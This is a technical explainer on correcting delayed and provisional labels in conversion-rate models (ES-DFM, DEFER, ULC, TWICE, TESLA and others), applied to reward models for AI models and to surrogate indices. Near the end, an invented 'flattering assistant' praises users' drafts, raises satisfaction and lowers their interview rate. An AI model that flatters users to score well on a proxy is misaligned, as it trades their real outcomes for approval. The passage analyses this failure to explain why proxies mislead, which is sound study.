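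That calculation assumes that the late conversions have already come in, which is true on average when traffic is steady. If the job-application assistant launches today and 1,000 people use it, then a week from now the stream will hold their 900 negatives and 100 positives, but no duplicates yet. With the right ES-DFM weights, the totals are 880 negatives and 110 positives, a positive rate of 11.1%. The model will underestimate the assistant's interview rate for weeks, until the other interviews come in. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem at the start of a sales promotion, when clicks surge and most of the purchases come later. They present it as a flaw in the Twitter method, but the short wait in ES-DFM only reduces the problem.

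### Replaying the real negatives

Duplicates also change how often the model trains on each kind of conversation. The 1,000 job-application conversations become 1,100 training examples, while 1,000 coding requests stay at 1,000 because users know within minutes whether the fix worked. The ES-DFM weights do not account for this difference.

*Real Negatives Matter* (Gu, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) removes it with a method called DEFER, which trains on every click twice, once after a short wait and again when its label is final. Every kind of click, converted or not, is therefore duplicated equally. In the interview example, the first pass has 900 negatives and 100 positives, and the second has 800 and 200. The weights again depend only on the conversion rate, which DEFER takes from the model's own prediction, and the probability pL of a late conversion, which it estimates with a trained classifier.

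| Method | Negatives and positives in training | Rate without weights | Weights for negatives and positives | Weighted totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-negative weighting (Twitter) | 1,000 and 200 | 16.7% | 0.96 and 1.2 | 960 and 240 |
| FSIW | 900 and 100 | 10% | 0.889 and 2 | 800 and 200 |
| ES-DFM | 900 and 200 | 18.2% | 0.978 and 1.1 | 880 and 220 |
| DEFER | 1,700 and 300 | 15% | 0.941 and 1.333 | 1,600 and 400 |

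The platform has to store every click until its second pass, which gets expensive when the window is long, so Gu and colleagues tried declaring a click a real negative before the window ended. On the Criteo logs, with a 30-day window, DEFER worked best with a three-day cutoff, and longer cutoffs made little difference.

The cutoff may explain why two tests of DEFER disagree. Gu and colleagues found it better than ES-DFM on Criteo. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, found it worse with a 30-day window. DEFER's log loss was 0.4800, against 0.3947 for ES-DFM. They attribute this to the replayed negatives, which were by then 30 days old. When they shortened the attribution window to one day, DEFER ranked clicks about as well as ES-DFM.

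In live tests at Alibaba, DEFER raised the conversion rate by 8.5%, where a conversion meant adding an item to the cart within a day. The baseline model was no longer being trained, so part of the gain probably came from fresh data rather than from DEFER's correction.

Chen and colleagues' results also help separate the effect of the duplicates from that of the weights. These are their log losses on the Criteo logs with the 30-day window:

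| Model | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Stops learning before the test | 0.4009 |
| Short wait, no duplicates, no weights | 0.5453 |
| Short wait, duplicates, no weights | 0.4055 |
| ES-DFM (the same, with weights) | 0.3947 |
| Oracle | 0.3869 |

Most of the improvement came from the duplicates, as in the interview example, where they raise the rate from 10% to 18.2% and the weights add the last 1.8 points. But without weights, training on fresh data still gave less accurate probabilities than not training at all.

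### Changing the label instead of the weight

*Label correction* changes a provisional negative's label rather than just its weight. A negative with a lower weight still trains the model to treat a user with those features as one who did not convert.

Wang and colleagues' method, ULC, is for models that a platform retrains daily or weekly on its collected data. It replaces the 0 on each unconverted click with w, the probability that the click will still convert. After a week without an interview, w is 0.111, so the 900 negatives count as 100 successes and 800 failures. Adding the 100 successes already observed gives a total of 200. Expectation-maximisation calculates the same probability in Chapelle's model using an assumed delay curve, whereas ULC trains a second model to estimate it using a counterfactual deadline. Wang and colleagues prove that if w is exactly right, training on the corrected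 labels is equivalent, on average, to training on the true ones.

In practice w tends to be too low, because the second model is also trained before all the late interviews have happened. Suppose the developer sets the counterfactual deadline two weeks ago. Of 900 people who were then a week past their conversation and had no interview, 75 have got one since and another 25 will get one later. The second model estimates w as 75/900, or 8.3%, which gives a corrected success rate of 17.5%. An earlier deadline would catch more of the late interviews but leave fewer and older conversations to learn from. Wang and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

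Chen and colleagues' method, DEFUSE, brought label correction to continuous training. They argue that the earlier importance weights are biased because they are calculated as if provisional negatives were real. DEFUSE divides the stream into early positives, late positives, real negatives and provisional negatives. The last two are indistinguishable when they arrive, so a classifier estimates the probability that a negative is provisional, and the example counts partly as a positive and partly as a negative.

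The interview example raises doubts about their explanation. DEFUSE gives the 100 early positives a weight of 1.1 and the 100 late ones a weight of 1, for a total of 210. The other 900 examples are observed negatives. The 100 provisional ones count as positives with a weight of 0.1, which adds 10, and the 800 real ones count as negatives with a weight of 1.1. The totals are therefore 220 positives and 880 negatives, the same as for ES-DFM, and algebraically they match for any p and L. With accurate estimates, the two methods have the same average, so any advantage of DEFUSE must come from how it handles timing or estimation errors. That advantage was small on the 30-day Criteo data, where log loss fell from 0.3947 to 0.3946, though the ranking of clicks improved somewhat more.

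A variant called Bi-DEFUSE avoids some of the correction. One part of the network predicts conversions during the short wait, and the labels for these are already final when training starts. Another part predicts later conversions, and the two predictions are added to get the conversion rate. In the interview example, each part would predict 10%, and only the second would need weights. Bi-DEFUSE worked better than plain DEFUSE for attribution windows of up to a week. In a live test with a 30-minute wait and a one-day window, it raised the conversion rate by 2.28%.

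### Editing a model that has already trained

*Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that corrects the trained model instead of its data. When a late conversion arrives, the method estimates how the model's parameters would differ if that click had been labeled positive from the start, and changes them by that amount. The team published a later version as *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions*.

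The estimate uses an *influence function*, a tool from statistics that approximates the effect of one data point on a fitted model. For n training examples, the change in the parameters θ is:

Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ Σⱼ [∇ℓ(xⱼ, 0) − ∇ℓ(xⱼ, 1)]

The sum runs over the clicks whose labels have changed. For each click, the two gradients ∇ℓ measure how the loss changes with the parameters, the first with the old label and the second with the new one. The Hessian H measures how sharply the loss over the whole dataset curves around the trained model. In directions where it curves sharply, the parameters change little, because moving them further would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

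This method is accurate only when few labels change at once, because it extrapolates linearly from the current model. For example, a model whose only parameter is the log-odds of success predicts 10% after training on the day-seven labels. If ten more interviews arrive, the formula moves the prediction to 11.05%, close to the 11% that full retraining would give. If all 100 arrive before the update, the formula gives 25%, while full retraining would give 20%.

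Calculating H directly is impractical for a large network, so Ding and colleagues turn the calculation into an optimization problem that standard training software can solve on small batches of data. On about 3 million Criteo clicks, the update took 14.8 seconds, or 1.1% of the original training time. With a ten-day gap between training and testing, it reduced log loss from 0.4187 to 0.3958. Full retraining reached 0.3930, ULC 0.3994 and FSIW 0.4020. The update had an advantage over ULC and FSIW because it used conversions that arrived during the ten days, which they had to predict.

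This approach needs no delay model or duplicates, but it doesn't correct for conversions that haven't happened yet. A model that has just trained on yesterday's clicks is therefore as biased as before.

### How long to wait

Yang and colleagues tried waits from about two minutes to eight hours on the Criteo logs. The best was around 15 minutes, by which time roughly 35% of conversions had arrived. Shorter waits performed only slightly worse, but waits of more than an hour clearly hurt performance. They suggest longer waits for expensive products, which people take longer to buy, but could not test this because the Criteo data does not include prices.

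Gaikwad uses information theory to estimate how much of the uncertainty about the final label disappears after a given wait. Before anyone observes a Criteo click, the uncertainty about its label is about 0.53 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Gaikwad estimates that a 12-hour window removes 0.24 nats, a little under half, and a 30-day window removes 0.52.

The same calculation for the interview example, with the exponential delays assumed earlier, gives:

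| Wait | Share of interviews that have arrived | Share of label uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | 37% |
| 14 days | 75% | 62% |
| 28 days | 94% | 87% |

The last column lags because an early interview settles one label completely, while everyone without an interview remains somewhat uncertain.

Gaikwad's theorems connect this to the amount of data a learner needs. One theorem shows that, in some cases, every learner needs at least on the order of d/η examples to reach a given accuracy, where d measures how flexible the class of models is and η is the share of label uncertainty that the window removes. If the window removes half as much uncertainty, this minimum doubles. Another theorem shows that a learner that already has the right probability for each missing label needs at most on the order of d/q examples, where q is the probability that a label arrives within the window.

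The two limits agree, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, only in the constructed cases, where positives and negatives are about equally common. When one label is much rarer, η can be far larger than q, and no one knows whether any learner can succeed with only d/η examples. Gaikwad conjectures that one can but has not proved it. The conjecture matters more than the theorems for conversions and interviews, because each is the less common outcome.

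Another theorem shows that waiting a moderate time for labels can work better than using them immediately when the total collection time is fixed and labels become more reliable with age. In a simulation built on those assumptions, an intermediate wait worked best, but in the Criteo logs accuracy kept improving with longer waits, up to 30 days.

This result differs from the 15-minute optimum on the same logs because the two experiments measured different things. Gaikwad split the clicks at random into training and test sets, so a longer wait improved the labels without making the model older. Yang and colleagues trained on each hour of data and tested on the next, so waiting made the model stale. They also added late conversions as duplicates, which left less to gain from waiting. Their test is more relevant to a continuously trained advertising model. The 30-day result is a better guide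 where conditions change slowly.

### Provisional labels on an assistant's responses

An assistant's developer could apply these weights to a reward model that uses the user's request and the assistant's response to predict whether the response will lead to a good outcome. A conversation with no reported interview after a week would enter training as a negative with a weight of 0.978. If an interview was reported later, the conversation would enter again as a positive with a weight of 1.1. Under label correction, a conversation with no reported interview after a week would enter with a label of 0.111 instead of 0.

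Training before labels are final is probably less urgent for assistants than for advertising systems. New campaigns appear every day, but what makes a good cover letter changes slowly, so a reward model trained on three-month-old outcomes may still be useful. The assistant may also have changed in the meantime, which is a separate problem.

Learning the weights is harder. Every method that corrects for outcomes still to come relies, directly or indirectly, on outcomes that have already arrived. ES-DFM needs a stream of final labels to train its classifiers, and FSIW and ULC need old examples whose later outcomes are known. Fake-negative weighting uses the model's own prediction instead, but it depends on every success eventually coming back as a duplicate, so unreported interviews bias it just as they bias a survival model. In advertising, shops' sales reports supply the final labels, but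 most assistants have no equivalent.

Without mature outcomes for each kind of advice, a developer might use the same average weights for all of them, and this favours advice that works quickly. Suppose two styles of advice both lead to interviews for 20% of users. With the first, 80% of the interviews come within a week, and with the second, 20% do. Each style has 1,000 users, and the developer uses the average weights for the two together:

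| Method | Estimate for the fast style | Estimate for the slow style |
|---|---|---|
| FSIW (no duplicates) | 30.0% | 8.6% |
| ES-DFM (with duplicates) | 21.1% | 19.0% |

Duplicates make the error much smaller, because each late interview is eventually counted towards the style that produced it. A developer with poor weights should therefore put more effort into collecting late outcomes than into refining the correction. But even a gap of two points would train the assistant towards the faster style for no good reason.

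The developer could build a mature set by following a random sample of users until their outcomes are known. Estimating the 11.1% chance of a late interview to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require about 950 people who had no interview after a week, and all of them would have to answer. That sample would give only a single average for one kind of task, so separate weights for each style of advice would require a sample of similar size per style.

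## Long windows, repeat purchases and refunds

A platform with a 30-day attribution window wants to train on each click after an hour, when only about a third of the eventual conversions have arrived. ES-DFM estimates the missing ones with classifiers that need final labels, so its delay estimates always rely on clicks at least a month old. TWICE, which Li and colleagues built for Kuaishou, gets newer information from late conversions. A purchase that arrives today from a three-week-old click is evidence about how long people wait, even though most clicks from that week still have no final label.

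### How TWICE separates the rate from the delay

TWICE starts from the product in the first section: the one-hour CVR is the 30-day CVR times the share of those conversions that arrive within an hour. It uses one model for the 30-day rate and another for the delays, and trains them on different data:

1. An hour after each click, the platform reads the label and trains on the click once. It multiplies the predicted 30-day rate by the predicted one-hour share, compares the result with the label, and adjusts only the rate model.
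2. Whenever a conversion arrives, up to 30 days after its click, the platform adjusts only the delay model.

The separation deals with the identification problem from survival models, since a low conversion rate and slow buyers can produce the same one-hour labels. If those labels could also change the delay model, training might mistake one cause for the other.

For an advertiser with a seven-day window, the platform multiplies the 30-day conversion rate by the share of those conversions that arrive within seven days, so it needs no extra model.

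### Correcting for the clicks behind each arrival

The delays of purchases made today are a biased sample. Suppose half of all buyers buy on the day they click and half on the next day. Yesterday an ad got 1,000 clicks, 10% of which lead to a purchase. Today a promotion brings 2,000 clicks, 20% of which lead to a purchase. Today's purchases then include 200 from today's clicks and 50 from yesterday's, so 80% are same-day purchases, although the true share is half.

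| Correction | Same-day purchases | Next-day purchases | Estimated same-day share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Divide by clicks | 200/2,000 = 0.10 | 50/1,000 = 0.05 | 67% |
| Divide by expected buyers | 200/400 = 0.50 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 50% |

TWICE uses expected buyers. The platform saves the predicted 30-day rate of every click when the click happens, and later adds up these predictions for all the clicks of a given age. With Rₖ as the expected buyers among clicks of age k, and qₖ as the share of conversions that take that long, the model gives this probability that a new arrival has delay k:

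Rₖqₖ / Σⱼ Rⱼqⱼ

(When the age ranges differ in length, the formula also divides each q by the length of its range.) With both shares at one half, the formula gives 200/(200 + 50), or 80%, which matches the arrivals. Training adjusts the q values until the predicted mix fits the observed one.

If the saved predictions are all too low by the same factor, the error cancels out. But if the rate model doesn't account for sale clicks converting twice as often, the expected numbers of buyers are 200 and 100, and the estimated same-day share is 67% again. The platform would then overestimate the share of the sale's conversions that had already arrived and underestimate the sale's final conversion rate.

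The formula also needs several clicks to compare. If TWICE grouped clicks by all their features, many groups would contain a single click, and the formula would give that click's actual delay a probability of 100% whatever the q values were. Li and colleagues therefore group clicks by ten coarse features. Using twenty features raised accuracy only slightly. Within each group, they assume that the delay pattern stays stable over the 30 days.

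### Combining several windows

Other methods avoid choosing a single waiting time. In *Follow the Prophet*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the Criteo logs to predict whether a click converts within 1, 7, 14, 21 or 30 days, with one output for each window. Each output trains only on clicks old enough to have a final label for its window, so the outputs with longer windows learn from older clicks.

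Another model sets the weight of each output for a given click. To train it, the researchers take old clicks whose 30-day labels are now final and train a "prophet" model on those labels as if they had been available immediately. For each old click, they check which output was closest to the prophet's prediction and train the weighting model to favour that output. The one-day output was closest for only 9% of the Criteo clicks, while the outputs for the three longest windows were each closest for about a quarter.

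The researchers also tested a plain model, delaying its training to let more conversions arrive. With a well-chosen delay, it beat every method they tried except their own. This is encouraging for an assistant's developer who has no data for estimating importance weights, because delaying training doesn't require that data.

*Online Conversion Rate Prediction via Multi-Interval Screening and Synthesizing under Delayed Feedback* (Liu, Ao and colleagues, 2024) presents MISS, a model that also has one output per waiting time. MISS adds late conversions to each output's training data as duplicates, so all the outputs estimate the 30-day rate, whereas the short-window outputs in *Follow the Prophet* necessarily underestimate it. A small network then combines the predictions. On Criteo, a simple average of the outputs did almost as well as this network, and both did clearly better than one output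 alone, so most of the benefit of combining came from having several waiting times.

*Personalized Interpolation*, from Meta, solves a narrower problem. Advertisers want different windows, and a separate model for each would take a lot of resources. Suppose a model predicts a conversion rate of 6% within one day and 10% within seven. The three-day rate must lie between them, and if half of the conversions between day one and day seven arrive by day three, the three-day rate is 8%. The method's designers set that fraction by choosing a curve, such as an exponential, and tuning its shape. The method doesn't learn a separate fraction for each click.

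### What the benchmark measures

Li and colleagues compared TWICE with ten earlier methods on the Criteo logs. They ran every method themselves, using the same network and tuning the learning rate separately for each. Their main measure was *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen click that converts than to a randomly chosen click that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

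| Method | AUC on Criteo |
|---|---|
| No correction, labels read after an hour | 0.8353 |
| Chapelle's model (DFM) | 0.8366 |
| FSIW | 0.8378 |
| ES-DFM | 0.8385 |
| ULC | 0.8392 |
| MISS | 0.8395 |
| TWICE | 0.8413 |
| Oracle with final labels | 0.8426 |

The oracle scores only 0.0073 higher than the uncorrected model, which means it ranks 73 more pairs of clicks correctly out of every 10,000. TWICE ranks 60 more than the uncorrected model. Gaikwad found a larger gap of about 0.02 on the same logs with short windows, but used a simpler model and split the clicks at random.

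Delay can do a lot of harm even when the gap in AUC is small, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. A model that halves every predicted conversion rate keeps the same AUC while halving every bid. Delay lowers AUC only when it affects some clicks more than others, for instance when sofa buyers take longer to buy than sock buyers.

Log loss does penalize predictions that are too low overall, but Li and colleagues report a suspiciously small gap there too, with a difference of 0.0106 between the uncorrected model and the oracle. A model trained on data that shows only a third of conversions should predict a rate of about 7.6% on Criteo instead of 22.7%, which alone should add roughly 0.11 to its log loss. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a model with a short wait and no correction was 0.158 worse than the oracle. The uncorrected model in the TWICE benchmark probably had more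 complete information than one-hour labels, perhaps from its initial training, but the paper doesn't explain why the gap is so small. The claim that TWICE closes 82% of the AUC gap and 90% of the log loss gap is therefore hard to interpret.

Comparisons between the methods don't depend on that baseline, but their results vary from paper to paper. In their own tests on Criteo, Liu and colleagues got an AUC of 0.8477 for MISS, higher than the oracle's in the TWICE benchmark. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, found that MISS did worse than ES-DFM on Taobao data. Each of the three papers ranks its own new method first.

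The detailed results suggest TWICE works for the reason its designers give. Training the delay model on raw arrivals lowered AUC from 0.8413 to 0.8397, and correcting for the number of clicks but not their quality lowered it to 0.8404. TWICE's advantage over MISS was much larger for conversions that took more than two weeks (0.00405) than for those that came within an hour (0.00012).

The eight-day live test at Kuaishou is stronger evidence because it measured revenue, which TWICE raised by 1.9% on a tenth of the traffic. The existing model, an improved version of FSIW, had the same features and network, and the researchers waited for every 30-day window to close before calculating the results. Conversions rose by 2.1%. The ratio of predicted to observed conversions rose from 0.961 to 0.990, so the average underestimate shrank from about 4% to 1%. Each hourly update needed five more minutes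 of data preparation.

### Many conversions from one click

So far, a label has been final once a conversion arrives. But a ride-hailing company may want to predict how many rides someone will take in the month after clicking on its ad. That label isn't final after the first ride, because more rides may follow before the month-long window closes.

Badanidiyuru Varadaraja and colleagues at Google solve this with a chain of models, each of which predicts the part of the count that is still missing. With a 30-day window and breaks at one and seven days, the chain works like this:

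1. A model for days 7 to 30 trains on clicks more than 30 days old. Its inputs include the number of rides in the first week.
2. A model for days 1 to 30 trains on clicks seven days old. Its target is the number of rides between day one and day seven, plus the first model's prediction for the rest.
3. The main model trains on clicks one day old. Its target is the number of rides on the first day, plus the second model's prediction for the rest.

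If a user takes one ride on the first day and the second model predicts 3.5 more, the main model trains on a label of 4.5. The number of rides so far is a useful input because frequent early riders usually stay frequent. It also lets the models adjust when behaviour changes, such as when users start taking their first ride later and early counts fall. But an error in the model for the last weeks passes through the chain into every fresh label.

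The researchers tested the chain on ads for mobile apps and measured log loss for predicted counts. Compared with a model trained only on final labels, the chain reduced the loss by 8.6% and an oracle reduced it by 9.1%. A model that ignored delay reduced it by 6.6% even though it heavily underestimated the counts, which shows how much fresh data helped on these ads. On campaigns less than ten days old, the model that ignored delay reduced the loss by only 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for the chain and 2.0% for the oracle.

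### Sales value that accumulates

Some advertisers bid according to how much money they expect a click to bring in. In *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released data on 7.16 million Taobao clicks that led to at least one purchase. More than half led to several purchases within the seven-day window. On average, only 40% of a click's final value came immediately, rising to a little over 60% after a day.

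The READER method has separate outputs for single and repeat buyers, because repeat buyers spend more and their totals vary more. At the first purchase, a model estimates the probability that the user will buy again, and READER uses this estimate to choose between the two outputs or mix them. Another model predicts how much more the total will grow, based on the click's features, the time since the click and the number of purchases so far.

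Suppose a user spends $30, and READER predicts a total of $50 and trains on a label close to that. The user then makes a second purchase of $20. Because more purchases could follow, READER raises its estimate to $60. When the window closes, the total is still $50, so the model trains on that total and also takes a smaller step away from the $60 label. The researchers call the second step unlearning, but it added little. Nearly all of the improvement in their tests came from predicting the remaining growth and training on the final total.

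READER's predictions fell within 20% of the true value for 26.1% of clicks, compared with 25.6% for the best simpler model. An ordinary model with immediate access to final values reached only 25.8%. The figure rose to 41.3% when the researchers also gave a two-output model data on which clicks would lead to repeat purchases. Incomplete labels therefore limit accuracy less here than not knowing which customers will buy again.

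### Purchases that end in a refund

A refund turns a positive label back into a negative one. The *net conversion rate* is the probability that a click leads to a purchase that the customer keeps:

net conversion rate = conversion rate × (1 − refund rate)

If 10% of clicks lead to a purchase and customers return 30% of purchases, the net rate is 7%. Late purchases make early estimates of this rate too low, and late refunds make them too high. These errors may cancel on average, but an ad with slow buyers and few refunds will still look worse than it is.

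Badanidiyuru Varadaraja and colleagues suggested, but did not test, recording a purchase as +1 and a refund as −1 in the period when each happens, with separate predictions for the two. *Entire Space Cascade Delayed Feedback Modeling for Effective Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) predicted net conversions, but with a model updated daily on final labels. Luo and colleagues developed TESLA, the first method to train on purchases and refunds as they arrive.

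TESLA predicts the conversion rate and the refund rate separately, and corrects each with the weights from ES-DFM. For refunds, it waits 15 minutes after the purchase and provisionally labels the purchase negative if there has been no refund by then. The two models share part of their network because refunds are much rarer than clicks and the refund model has less data to learn from.

The researchers first compared predicting net conversions directly with predicting purchases and refunds separately. With a simple correction based on duplicates, the direct model overestimated net conversions by 24%, while the separate predictions overestimated them by 4%. In the direct model, people who never buy and people who return their purchase get the same label, although the second group looks much more like customers.

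They then tested TESLA on 41 million Taobao clicks, with 3.7 million purchases and 2 million refunds. They deliberately included many users with high refund rates, so these figures don't represent Taobao as a whole. TESLA's AUC for net conversions was 0.7588, compared with 0.7552 for DEFER, the best earlier method, and 0.7643 for an oracle. The correction for late refunds contributed little to TESLA's result. With separate networks, adding the refund wait and weights raised AUC from 0.7546 to 0.7555. Sharing part of the network then raised it to 0.7579. The rest of the gain came from a training rule that gives more weight to fast purchases and fast refunds. That rule suits a shop but would be risky for an assistant whose best advice takes a long time to work.

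### When success can be undone

Some of an assistant's work counts as a success at first, and only failures take time to appear. For example, a coding assistant's edit counts as a success once the user accepts it, unless someone later undoes it. The editor Cursor tracks whether its edits persist, as a later section describes. The likelihood for such data is Chapelle's with the labels swapped.

Let u be the probability that someone eventually undoes an edit, and G(t) the share of those reversals that happen by time t, with density g(t). An edit undone after a delay of d contributes:

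u g(d)

An edit still in place at age e is either good, with probability 1 − u, or bad but not yet undone, with probability u(1 − G(e)). It contributes the sum, which simplifies to:

1 − u G(e)

Dividing the good part by this sum gives the probability that an edit still in place is good:

(1 − u) / (1 − u G(e))

Suppose users eventually undo 30% of edits, and half of these reversals happen by day seven. Of 1,000 edits, 850 are still in place after a week, and 700 of those are good, so the probability is 0.70/0.85, or 82%. With exponential delays, it changes as follows:

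| Age of the edit | Edits still in place | Chance that one still in place is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 100% | 70% |
| 7 days | 85% | 82% |
| 14 days | 77.5% | 90% |
| 28 days | 71.9% | 97% |

An early reading now overstates success, because 85% of edits look good after a week but only 70% are good. Label correction works as before. Each of the 850 edits that still look good enters training with a label of 0.82 instead of 1, for a total of about 700 successes.

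If users take time to accept an edit as well, the two likelihoods combine. Let p be the probability that the user ever accepts it, f(d) the density of the delay before acceptance, and F(e) the share of acceptances that come by age e. There are three kinds of record:

| What the developer has seen | Contribution to the likelihood |
|---|---|
| Not accepted by age e | 1 − p F(e) |
| Accepted after d, still in place r days later | p f(d) × (1 − u G(r)) |
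| Accepted after d, undone r days later | p f(d) × u g(r) |

This is TESLA's split between purchases and refunds, written as a survival model. It also assumes that, given the features, how long a user takes to accept an edit is unrelated to whether the edit is good. Luo and colleagues found that customers who are more likely to return purchases also tend to return them sooner, so a developer should check for similar patterns.

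Early labels can bias a developer's comparison of two styles of code. Suppose users eventually undo 30% of the edits in each style. In the first, 80% of the reversals come within a week because the mistakes are obvious, while in the second only 20% do. After a week, 76% of the first style's edits are still in place, compared with 94% of the second's, so the early labels favour the code whose faults take longer to find. This is arguably a worse bias than the one in the job application example, where early labels favoured advice that works quickly.

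In real projects, changes to newly added code usually come well after the first week. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines of code that AI agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects, for at least five months each. With each accepted batch of changes weighted equally, later commits changed or deleted 34.5% of human lines, 24.1% of lines from developer-supervised assistants, and 38.0% of lines from Devin, a more autonomous agent. Among the lines that changed, the median time to the first change was about 40 days. If reversals in the example above were that slow, surviving for a week would raise the chance that an edit is good from 70% to only about 72.5%.

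A changed line is not necessarily bad, either. Of the commits that modified agents' code, 35.6% fixed bugs, while 38.3% made improvements or added features. A developer who counts every change as a failure would train the assistant to avoid code that people want to build on. In a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tried to identify the reasons for changes automatically. Language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. Keyword rules did much worse, and their results suggested a difference between Devin's code and human code that the human labels did not confirm.

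Counting every changed line as an independent failure can also mislead, because one commit can reformat thousands of lines. The follow-up compared Devin's code with human code across projects, using 22 versions of the analysis. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 versions showed Devin's code being modified sooner, but only 3 did after adjusting for lines in the same project changing together. For the supervised assistants, the choice of method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction.

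Code is easier to track than job applications because version control records every change without anyone having to report it. But while an unreported interview makes the assistant's advice look like a failure, edits in a project that the user abandoned because the code didn't work look like a success, since nobody undoes them. A developer could count only the days on which someone was still working on the project, but this treats abandonment as ordinary censoring, so the estimate will still be too favourable if people abandon projects because of bad code.

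## Predicting late outcomes from early signals

The corrections so far use outcomes that arrive within weeks or months, but some decisions can't wait that long. A newspaper that offers subscribers a discount may want to know the effect on revenue over three years, yet it must set next year's discounts well before then. Companies in this position use a *proxy*, an early signal used in place of the later outcome, such as how much subscribers read in the months after the offer. A developer who compares two versions of an assistant by their immediate ratings is also using a proxy.

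Medicine has used proxies for decades, with mixed results. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Regulators granted it accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque, although two late-stage trials gave conflicting results on whether it helped patients.

### The surrogate index

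A single signal rarely captures everything that a treatment does. A *surrogate index* combines several early signals into one prediction of the late outcome. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used one to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take past data in which the late outcome is known, and train a model to predict it from the early signals and the user's features.
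2. Run a randomized experiment and record the early signals in both groups.
3. Predict the late outcome for each user in the experiment, average the predictions in each group and subtract.

Let A be the treatment (1 for the discount, 0 for none), X the features known beforehand, S the early signals and Y the late outcome. Then:

index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], fitted on past data

estimated effect = average index when A = 1 − average index when A = 0

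The estimate equals the true average effect under three assumptions:

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding in the experiment | A is independent of S(a) and Y(a), given X | Nothing hidden influences both who gets the treatment and how they turn out |
| Surrogacy | A is independent of Y, given S and X | The treatment affects the late outcome only through the early signals |
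| Comparability | Y given S and X has the same distribution in both datasets | The link between early and late is the same now as in the past data |

Here S(a) and Y(a) are the signals and outcome that a user would have under treatment a. With purely random assignment, the derivation for the treated group takes four lines:

E[Y(1)] = E[Y | A = 1], by random assignment

= E[ E[Y | S, X, A = 1] | A = 1 ], by averaging over the signals and features

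= E[ E[Y | S, X] | A = 1 ], by surrogacy

= E[ index(S, X) | A = 1 ], by comparability

The same steps work for the control group. Randomization satisfies the first assumption, provided every user has some chance of being assigned to either group. It doesn't ensure surrogacy or comparability, and the experiment can't test them directly until late outcomes arrive.

Picking the better option for each user requires less than this. Yang, Eckles and colleagues show that an index is good enough if it gets the sign of the effect right for every type of user. If a discount brings in $30 from a certain group and the index predicts $5, the newspaper still makes the right choice, so the error loses it no money.

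### A flattering assistant

Suppose a developer wants to predict interviews from satisfaction at the end of the conversation. In this invented example, 30% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users in the past data went on to get an interview. The developer then tests a new model that praises people's drafts more warmly, and satisfaction rises from 50% to 80%. The index forecasts that the interview rate will rise from 20% to 26%:

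old model: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

new model: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

Months later, the outcomes for 1,000 users of each model might look like this:

| | Old model | Flattering model, forecast | Flattering model, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Interviews among them | 150 | 240 | 160 |
| Dissatisfied users | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Interviews among them | 50 | 20 | 20 |
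| Interview rate | 20% | 26% | 18% |

The surrogacy assumption failed. Among satisfied users, 30% of those with the old model got an interview but only 20% of those with the new one, so the choice of model affects interviews even after accounting for satisfaction. Comparability also fails for the experiment as a whole, but only because surrogacy does, since the past data still describe the old model correctly.

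Fresher data would therefore not solve the problem. If the developer refits the index on the final outcomes of both groups, without recording which model each user had, the interview rate for satisfied users becomes 310 out of 1,300, or 23.8%. The refitted index predicts an interview rate of 16.9% for the old model and 21.1% for the flattering one, so it still ranks the worse model higher.

### Hidden causes and the surrogate paradox

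Satisfaction may have predicted interviews because strong candidates are easier to write a good letter for, so they leave the conversation happier, and employers also prefer them. In that case, satisfaction never caused any interviews. The flattering model adds 300 weaker candidates to the satisfied group, but their chance of an interview stays at 10%, which alone would leave the overall rate at 20%. The other two points are due to direct harm, for example because people who hear that their draft is excellent don't revise it.

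A hidden cause of this kind violates surrogacy even when the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early signal. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, give the example of a streaming service, where people with more free time watch more and keep their subscriptions longer. An index fitted on past data attributes some of the effect of free time to viewing, and so overestimates the effect of increased viewing on retention.

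The error can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a signal that correlates with good outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. The flattering assistant is one case. Bibaut and colleagues describe another, where a change makes loyal subscribers watch much more and wavering subscribers watch slightly less. Average viewing rises, but so do cancellations, because some wavering subscribers leave and the loyal ones were never going to.

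### What instruments and extra measurements repair

Companies that run many experiments can estimate what the early signal causes, instead of what it merely accompanies. Random assignment in an old experiment has nothing to do with free time or the strength of a candidate, so it can serve as an *instrumental variable*, a source of variation in the signal that is unrelated to the hidden cause. Bibaut and colleagues look for a function h of the early signals that gives the right average outcome in every group of every past experiment:

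E[Y − h(S) | A] = 0

Here A identifies the past experimental group. Suppose that in earlier tests, a friendlier greeting raised satisfaction by 10 points and left interviews unchanged. The method would then estimate that satisfaction has no effect on interviews, and would forecast no change for the flattering model instead of a six-point gain. This removes the part of the error due to confounding, but the forecast still misses the two-point direct harm.

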